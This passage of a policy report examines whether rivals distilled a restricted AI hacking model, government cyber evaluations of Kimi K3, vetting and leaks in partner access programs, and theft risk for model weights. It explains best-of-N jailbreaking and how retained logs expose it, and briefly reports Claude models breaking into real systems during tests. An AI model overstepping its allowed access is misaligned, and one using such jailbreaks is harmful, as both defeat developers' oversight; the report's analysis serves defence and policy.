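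On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated. The ministry called the accusations baseless and pointed to the very short time between the two models' releases. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That claim has no bearing on what Moonshot did, though if true it would make the American complaint hypocritical.

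*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who also objected, calling the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointing out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. They may be right about the law, but the security of a two-tier release depends only on whether rivals gained the withheld abilities, which they could do legally.

Better evidence of copying came from people who used K3, whose reports Mowshowitz collected in *On Kimi K3*. One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Others noticed that its written reasoning followed Claude's habits, such as ending with decisions about formatting. A researcher found that K3, like Claude, gave a lower probability of an AI bubble bursting when the question involved investing in Anthropic.

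These signs suggest that K3 learned from Claude's output, but they don't show that the output came from Fable 5. Anthropic says Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models by February. K3 could have picked up all of these habits from those exchanges. It could also have picked up some from text that Claude wrote and people posted online.

Estimates of how much the copying helped are rough. Mowshowitz thought that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but explained nowhere near all of it. Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that distillation accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, with 3 points from imitating Claude's answers and 12 from using frontier models to grade or select Moonshot's own training data. Interconnects wrote that distillation contributed to "a relatively small degree"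 at most, and credited K3's quality to good engineering, including architecture changes that Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times more efficient than for Kimi K2.

### What the dates rule out

The public could use Fable 5 from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in just the 15 days between Fable's return and K3's launch. His count omits the three days of access in June, which matter more than their number suggests.

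The dates rule out a large role for Fable in K3's basic training. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and training a model of that size from scratch takes far longer than five weeks. K3's training data also reportedly ends in early 2026, months before Fable existed.

But developers do most of their distillation after basic training, when they teach the finished base model to reason, write code and use tools. Moonshot had 37 days between Fable's launch and K3's. If it had collected answers as fast as Alibaba's operators allegedly did, it would have had about 1.9 million exchanges before the shutdown on June 12, probably enough to produce the 10,000 or so transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. It could then have spent the rest of June training on the answers it had already collected.

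Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers to refine K3, but not to build it. Nobody has published evidence that it did. Anthropic's misuse report does include one distillation case, so at least one party has tried to copy a model of this class.

### How well K3 could hack

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after Kratsios's accusation. The two institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. They compared it with the leading American models and with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

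The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so they compared K3 with the abilities that the public versions are supposed to withhold. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% | 15% |
| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
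| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 | 34% |

The NIST page gives the first two ExploitBench scores as whole numbers. The exact figures, including the 76.2%, come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

ExploitBench gives a model partial credit for making the program crash, more for reading and writing memory it should not be able to reach, and more again for taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 never reached that stage, so its 32.2% is all partial credit. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

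The Last Ones simulates an attack across about 20 machines on four connected networks, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 did better here, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the two best American models had done so in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberately planted route to the target, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

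In the last column of the table, GLM-5.2 stands in for the student before training and the American models for the teacher. The gap recovered on ExploitBench is (32.2 − 24.4) / (76.2 − 24.4), or 7.8 points out of 51.8. The network figure is higher, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3's six extra steps were probably easier than the eleven or twelve that still separated it from the American models.

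GLM-5.2 is an imperfect baseline because another company made it. The proper baseline would be a copy of K3 trained without Fable's answers, which only Moonshot could provide. GLM-5.2's advantage is that Z.AI released it on June 16, too soon after Fable's launch for Fable's answers to have contributed much. If K3 would have at least matched GLM-5.2 without Fable's answers, those answers closed at most 15% of the gap on ExploitBench. The true figure is probably much lower, because K3's size, its new architecture and Moonshot's own training must account for some of the improvement.

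### Why K3 was behind

The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's classifiers may explain K3's low scores. On this view, Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks. Because the classifiers had blocked advanced hacking requests, those answers would have included few examples of hacking, and K3 would have learned to code well without learning to write exploits. If this is right, a rival can copy the public version without gaining the withheld abilities, which would be very good news for two-tier releases.

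K3's results on other tests fit this explanation. It came first in a popular ranking for front-end programming, ahead of Fable 5, and third on a broad index of AI ability. A security tester quoted by Mowshowitz was surprised that such a good coding model did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of the tester's security benchmarks.

But the same pattern would have appeared without the classifiers. The Claude models that Moonshot is known to have collected answers from could hardly write exploits, so their answers would have contained few working exploits to learn from. Another user told the tester that all open-weight models had shown this weakness, and thought limited reasoning ability was the likelier cause.

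K3 was also probably not unusually bad at hacking for its general ability. A preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. K3 was somewhat better than GLM-5.2. K3 looks weak at hacking mainly in comparison with its best coding results, and Mowshowitz thought that its benchmarks overstated its ability.

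The simpler explanation is that Fable contributed little to K3. Going by the dates, Moonshot could have used Fable only in the last few weeks of work on K3. K3's overall score also fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and a big boost from a much stronger teacher should have pushed it above that trend. If Moonshot barely used Fable, K3's scores don't show whether the classifiers would have protected the withheld abilities from a rival that used Fable heavily.

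The tests may also have understated what K3 could do. Because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. But bad luck is unlikely to explain why K3 never achieved full code execution on the 41 tasks. If it had even a 10% chance on each task, it would fail all of them only about 1% of the time.

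A more serious problem is that V8 is an especially hard target. In Moonshot's own test on other software, where the agent had a hint, K3 ran code of its choice in a third of the tasks. Mowshowitz also reports another outside test, in which K3 matched GPT-5.5. So K3 could write working exploits for some targets, and its score of zero on V8 doesn't show that ordinary software is safe from it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that K3 was a strong model built mostly without Fable, and that its hacking skills matched its general ability. The classifiers may have helped slightly. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on Fable's permitted answers and one on other material of similar quality, and compare how well they hack. Anthropic could run this test itself, and its tests of models trained on its own transcripts are already close to it.

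### After K3

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer cyber ranges, which made K3's low scores much less reassuring. K3 had trailed far behind the leading American models in July, so Moonshot took about three months to reach a level that Anthropic had restricted to approved users in June.

Timing doesn't rule out copying by Moonshot here, because Fable 5 and its successor had been on public sale for almost four months. But Moonshot could plausibly have made this progress without copying, because most of the improvement remained when it removed the security material and so probably came from general coding training. Claude's answers could also have contributed to that training, since the cyber classifiers would not have interfered with it. Without Moonshot's training records, outsiders can't tell how much those answers contributed.

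K3.1 Pro also changes how to interpret the July tests, in which the institutes measured K3 as released. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so a few more months of training were enough to bring K3 to Mythos-level hacking. Anyone can now download K3's weights and train them further, though few groups can do so on Moonshot's scale.

The accusations have continued but have not led to direct sanctions for distillation. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of October, Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight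 developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Uren notes that Washington came close to listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in June, but held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. The reasons he gives for the proposed listings, where he gives any, do not include distillation.

Anthropic has relied on technical measures instead. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the newest one, which blocks a trick for making Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. It applies to every developer account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

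Some evidence suggests that such measures work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is true, at least one leading Chinese developer relied a good deal on American models' answers, and losing them slowed it down. But the claim comes from a single anonymous source. New American limits on the use of advanced chips abroad may also delay the model further. On November 23, Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead, and said that a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

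## How are partners vetted, and how has access leaked through them?

An outsider who gets into an approved account can use the stronger version itself, with safeguards already lifted, whereas a rival that copies Fable's answers gets only part of the withheld abilities. The risk depends on whom the developer approves, how well it checks them and what it notices afterward. In April 2026, a small group began using Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors on the day Anthropic announced the model.

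### Which defenders should come first

The 2025 proposal for differential access has three levels: Promote Access for weak capabilities, Manage Access for stronger ones, and Deny by Default for the most dangerous. The few defenders approved under Deny by Default would work under continuous monitoring, perhaps only inside a supervised environment.

The proposal includes a sample scheme for Manage Access. "Keystone defenders", such as the makers of operating systems and security products, get the full model with minimal safeguards. Startups, smaller security vendors and independent researchers get a partly restricted version, which might write a demonstration exploit but would not plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with ordinary safeguards.

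Keystone defenders get access first because a flaw they fix is fixed for millions of other people. For the same reason, they are prime targets for foreign intelligence services, and access to a powerful hacking model makes them even more attractive. The proposal relies on their better security to offset this risk. That is plausible for companies like Apple and Microsoft, but less so for the smaller organizations further down the list.

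### Project Glasswing: access by invitation

Anthropic's initial approach was close to Deny by Default. It chose the Glasswing partners itself, looking for organizations whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but Anthropic did not list them in the announcement. It also did not say how it checked compliance, how many employees at each partner could use the model, or what would lead it to remove a partner. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging how well the first 200 or so organizations could protect their access.

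In June, Anthropic said it would consult the US government on expanding access to Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organizations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

### The Cyber Verification Program: access by application

Security workers can now apply for Mythos 5.2 without an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which all include Mythos 5.2 but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the model's cyber safeguards.

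The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a physical government ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, Mythos was available only to organizations on Anthropic's list. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can therefore now get a version of it, although that version keeps more of its safeguards in place.

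Red Team Access also lets users develop exploits and break into networks with the owner's permission, which are the main abilities Fable is meant to withhold. Only organizations can apply. An in-house team must document its company's security program, for example with a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work.

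Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Applicants for the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks, use devices the organization controls and have logins that resist phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). They must also replace their API keys (the passwords that let software use the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

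An attestation is only the applicant's word, and the published rules mention no audit of the background checks or the devices. Anthropic's system does enforce some of the controls. A workspace stays inactive until its settings comply, and if an organization exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access.

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. Approval covers only independent bug hunting and security work on the organization's own systems. A security firm needs a second approval to work for clients, who may receive finished results but may not prompt the model. Offering an unapproved service is grounds for removal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. The rules give no schedule for rechecking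 approved users and no figures for approvals or removals.

### The biology program

Biology researchers apply separately, through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos and leaves the others in place. The cyber program relaxes the cyber safeguards but keeps the biology ones, so approval under one program doesn't give anyone an unrestricted model.

Much less is public about this program. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company was setting it up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply but gives no criteria for accepting them, and there is no public equivalent of the cyber program's lists of evidence, security controls and user limits. Some secrecy may be sensible, since an impostor could use a published checklist to learn what to forge,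 but Anthropic evidently decided that publishing was worth this risk for the cyber program.

OpenAI says somewhat more about its own program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The terms in *Trusted access for biology research* limit use to work that the institution has authorized and that the application describes, such as developing vaccines or analyzing genomes. This makes the institution partly responsible for supervising its researchers, as it already is in the laboratory.

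### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's program, now part of Daybreak, has strict login rules for individuals. According to OpenAI, an applicant for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Once this protection is on, users can no longer sign in by password or text message, so a thief who tricks an approved researcher into revealing a password cannot log in without the key.

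Daybreak Red requires stronger verification and is open to organizations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but it does not publish a detailed list of accepted evidence as Anthropic does. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and customers can reach it only from approved network addresses.

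The tier also determines which models are available with relaxed safeguards. At the end of November, OpenAI kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, and on GPT-6 Astra too unless the user belonged to an organization with Red approval. To get fewer refusals, Blue users had to use less capable models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic includes its strongest model even in its lowest tier, so an impostor who got into the lowest tier would gain more from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

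| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Published checks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | ID or business registration; attested login controls | None by default |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Proof of professional testing; attested background checks, devices and network controls | 75 |
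| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Authorized offensive tests of critical systems | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on, malware protection and a joint review with the US government | 25 |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organizations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, checking flaws | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key | None published |
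| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations, with rare exceptions | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | "Stronger verification", without details | None published |

OpenAI bans reselling Daybreak access or passing it on to customers. Individuals can lose their access if they turn off the required account security. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind a failed verification, so an honest applicant may never learn why they failed.

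The verification process has also failed. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in the process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to verify again. It called the issue its own error but did not disclose what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. If the fault let people in without a proper check, it could have affected many accounts at once, however carefully their owners behaved.

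### What 30 days of records can show

A developer that checks identities still needs to monitor what approved users do, as *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues by analogy with banks' rules against money laundering. An initial identity check can't detect a customer who gradually turns to misuse. Monitoring can detect the misuse, but the developer can't tell who is responsible unless it has verified its users' identities.

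Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models, including Fable, took effect on June 9. It affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic stored nothing after answering. Nothing changed for most consumers, because Anthropic already kept their records.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of what the records can reveal. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one of 500 versions succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A filter that examines each request separately stops nearly all of them but can't detect that they are related. Someone with the records can see that one person tried the same thing 500 times and act on it.

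Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be easier to recognize from a series of requests than from any single one. A user may request a list of a company's servers, then help reading a configuration file, then a script that copies data. Each request is ordinary for a network administrator, but together they may look like an attempt to steal data.

The records also help after a leak. If the developer discovers an intruder within 30 days of the intruder's first request, it can review all the requests and see what the intruder obtained. After that, the earliest records may be gone, although Anthropic may keep records longer if an automated system flagged them.

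Keeping this material creates its own risk, since it may include customers' source code and unpatched flaws. Anthropic's employees can't read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each viewing. Anthropic says it does not use the retained material to train new models.

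Many businesses objected anyway. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt them under their privacy rules. Within three months, Anthropic let eligible customers return to zero retention for the time being. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps monitoring data on cloud machines the customer controls.

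The exception also covers the stronger version, Mythos 5.2. Eligible members of the cyber program who already had zero retention can keep it until the new system is ready. The live classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic can't later search a month of their traffic for patterns. Under the new system, automated monitoring continues, but the customer's own staff do any human review by default. This should work well against an outsider who has stolen a password, but it may work badly if the person misusing the model is one of the reviewers or a manager they report to.

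### The April leak

Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a small group in a private chat on the messaging service Discord had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the chat was dedicated to finding information about unreleased AI models, and the group said it acted out of curiosity.

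A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had used the model regularly since launch day, though not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access at the time, but the claim that the group did no hacking depends on the person's word.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It did not name the vendor, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity beyond that environment. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the full scope was still unclear.

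Weak access control at a supplier let a group of users reach Anthropic's Mythos model, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken earlier from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group did not have to defeat the model's safeguards or break into Anthropic's central systems.

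The leak came through a supplier working for Anthropic, not one of the defenders Anthropic had chosen, so stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. The customer rules Anthropic has since published would help against a similar leak only if its suppliers follow equivalent rules. Keys that expire within a week might have interrupted the group's access, though an accomplice at the supplier might have provided new ones.

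The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after first gaining it. Anthropic either had not noticed or had not yet cut the group off. A search for hacking might well have missed the group if it really did use the model for other things. Anthropic would have been more likely to catch it by checking whether each session belonged to a named person with a reason to use the model.

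The leak probably did little damage, going by what Bloomberg's source said. But a criminal group with the same access could have spent two weeks writing exploits with a model that no public model matched. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. His worry about how hard it was to get in is reasonable, but he offered no evidence that China had done so.

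### The suspected China-linked access

In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials had imposed that month's export controls partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The Semafor report relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organization had gained access, how, and how the White House had learned of it. Without these details, nobody outside the government can tell whether the suspected route was a partner, a contractor, a stolen password or something else. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. That doesn't rule out the access, because officials may have chosen not to share intelligence with the company.

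How the dispute ended gives some reason to doubt that this suspicion was the main motive. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable, but a better classifier on the public version would not stop a Chinese group from using Mythos through somebody's account. Officials may have settled that question separately, or decided that the suspicion was wrong. The report is a reason to investigate partners' accounts, but it contains too little evidence to count as a second known leak.

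### How the odds grow with the number of partners

Even careful partners add up to a considerable risk. If each of n organizations has a yearly chance p of leaking access, and the leaks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one organization gets through the year without a leak. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them do.

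With p at 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 33% for 40 organizations, 78% for 150, and 87% for the 200 or so that had access to Mythos Preview by June. The 1% is only an assumption, so the table also gives results for safer and riskier partners.

| Organizations with access | 0.1% yearly chance each | 1% yearly chance each | 5% yearly chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 150 | 14% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
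| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

If each partner has a 1% chance of a leak each year, a developer can have no more than ten partners and keep the total yearly risk below 10%. With 200 partners, each one's yearly risk would have to be about 0.05%, or one leak in roughly 1,900 years, which few organizations could credibly promise.

The 2026 record is too short to show the real leak rate. About 50 organizations had access from April 7 to June 2, and about 200 from then until the program changed in October. That comes to at most 77 organization-years, without subtracting the June suspension. One leak in that time would be a rate of about 1.3% per organization per year. But the April leak came from a supplier that isn't in the count, and any leak that nobody noticed is missing too. The calculation shows only that 1% is not an absurd guess.

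A high chance of a leak also doesn't imply a high chance of disaster, because the developer can cut off outsiders' hosted access once it discovers the leak. The length of leaks therefore matters as much as their number. With 150 partners, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, the developer should expect 1.5 leaks a year. If each lasts two weeks, as in April, outsiders get 21 days of use a year. If the developer detects each within two days, they get three. Reducing the list to about 21 partners would achieve the same, but it would leave most of the defenders without the model.

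The list may also grow far beyond 200, given how many users Anthropic expects to need these capabilities. If 100,000 approved users each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, there would be ten leaks a year on average. At that scale, the developer has to assume that some accounts are compromised at any time and limit what each account can do. Anthropic's tiers set such limits. Its products that run Mythos in the background do too, because a thief who gets into one can't prompt the model directly.

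### Why the leaks would not be independent

One event can expose several partners at once. Partners may share a contractor, a login service or a cloud provider, and a fault in the developer's identity check can let in many impostors. A foreign intelligence service may also use the same technique against every partner, and Anthropic had published the names of the first Glasswing partners. A single supplier has already been the common factor in a different kind of failure. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests all arose in evaluations built by the same partner.

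If the average risk per partner stays the same, shared causes lower the chance of any leak in a given year but make bad years much worse. In the extreme case, 150 partners all depend on one contractor and can leak only through it. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of any leak is then 1%, compared with 78% if the partners leaked independently, but when a leak happens all 150 leak together.

In a less extreme and more realistic example, a skilled attacker targets the whole list in one year out of ten, and each partner's risk that year is 5.5%. In the other nine years it is 0.5%, so the average is still 1%. The chance of at least one leak among 150 partners in a year falls from 78% to about 58%. But the chance of five or more, which might overwhelm a developer that could handle one leak at a time, rises from about 2% to about 9%.

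A company with 5,000 employees using the model offers many more ways for access to leak than a team of ten, so counting organizations understates the risk from large ones. The 75-user limit in Red Team Access helps reduce this risk where a leak would do the most harm. Defense Access has no default limit.

An attacker will also look for the partner with the weakest security. Adding one careless partner to 149 careful ones hardly changes the average risk, but a determined attacker may then need to break into only that one. Minimum security standards therefore matter more than a good average, especially if someone checks that partners meet them.

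### Does a public version shorten the list?

Anthropic's list kept growing after June, despite Fable's release. By autumn, Anthropic had replaced invitations with applications. Nobody can observe whether the list would have grown even faster without Fable.

Fable 5.1's looser rules on searching source code for flaws probably removed some reasons to apply. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool, to intervene about 60% less often per session. A company that only wants to find and fix flaws in its own code can now do much of this without approval. Business customers can also have Mythos scan their code through Anthropic's Claude Security product without joining the cyber program.

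Professional testers still need the stronger version because Fable continues to redirect break-in tests and exploit writing to weaker models. Anthropic says its Red Team Access reviews are taking longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand. A better public version satisfies mostly applicants who would have needed only the lowest tier, so the people left on the list are those with the most dangerous permissions.

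A public version may do more to reduce unauthorized demand. The Discord group wanted to try a model that nobody outside the list could use. If Fable had come out on the same day, the group could have satisfied most of its curiosity with a subscription. Criminals and foreign intelligence services want the abilities Fable withholds, so they would still have a reason to look for a careless partner.

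Even a much shorter list of partners would leave a considerable risk. If each partner had a 1% risk of a leak in a year, and the public version halved the number of partners from 200 to 100, the chance of at least one leak that year would fall from 87% to 63%. Keeping all 200 partners but cutting each one's risk to 0.1% would lower it to 18%.

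## How well are the weights guarded against insiders and thieves?

Approved partners don't normally hold the stronger version's weights. They only send requests to machines that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, so someone who breaks into a partner's account can't copy the weights. The contractors who got access to Mythos Preview in April didn't get its weights, according to rud.is.

Weights given to partners can leak. Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum.

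### Who has a copy

The developer's own researchers and engineers work most closely with the weights because they train and run the model. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, but expects developers to increasingly confine them to data centers.

A thief inside Anthropic could also find a more convenient version to steal than Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models mentions a "helpful-only" version from the training process, which has no safeguards, so the thief would not need to train away any refusals.

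Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft need the weights too, since they can't answer requests without a working copy of the model.

A public launch multiplies these copies. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and each such group of chips can serve only so many users at once. If 20 groups are enough for 200 partners and the public needs another 2,000 groups, a public launch means about a hundred times as many machines hold Mythos, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. If the public model were separate and weaker, the extra machines would hold only that model. The number of people with privileged access grows more slowly, since one team can run many machines, but each new data center brings its own technicians, suppliers and software.

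Anthropic acknowledges this in its August risk report. According to rud.is's summary, the company expects theft to become harder to prevent as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies. It also expects the weights to become more tempting as it closes other routes to an unrestricted model. A criminal who can jailbreak Fable has little need to steal the weights, but theft becomes relatively more attractive if the classifiers hold and Anthropic vets its partners well.

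### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and defined each level by the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
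| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

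The same intelligence agency can count as a level 4 or level 5 threat, depending on how badly it wants the model. Even level 5 security does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" determined attacks by agencies whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

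A $10 million operation costs far less than training a frontier model, so a state that wanted Mythos-level hacking ability and couldn't build it could easily justify the cost of a level 4 attack. Whether it would go further probably depends on how soon it expected to have a similar model of its own.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's current standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), part of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Despite the similar name, it covers a different set of attackers from RAND's level 3. ASL-3's security requirements are meant to protect the weights from most criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies.

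Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists three threats that the standard does not cover: state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and could combine previously unknown flaws into new attacks, and "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so the standard does not cover theft by the employees best placed to take a copy.

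According to the policy history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The company called the revision minor, but it removed a large part of the insider problem from what Anthropic had promised to solve.

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, sets a higher goal for the whole industry. It recommends that developers guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it refers to RAND's level 4. Mowshowitz welcomes both in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's own protection had not met this goal by August. Sophisticated insiders and well-equipped state attackers were still out of scope in that month's risk report, which covers the Mythos-class models, and according to the report,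 no frontier developer can currently stop them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's scale. It recommends about level 2 for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. These are minimums, so Google's actual security may be better. But level 2 would not reliably stop a criminal syndicate, which would have an obvious use for a stolen hacking model.

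The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tighter security for models rated "high" but does not commit the company to a RAND security level. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra the top rating for cybersecurity, so the weights behind its public service are among the most dangerous any company holds.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on December 4 that outside security reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3. Two people familiar with the matter disclosed the rating. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes the same story but puts both companies below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they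 were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can't see most of the controls. But it does little to answer the main criticism, since Anthropic agreed in its own August report that its safeguards would not reliably stop a capable state. It is still unclear whether the company has fully reached level 3, and the wide insider exclusion is one reason to doubt it.

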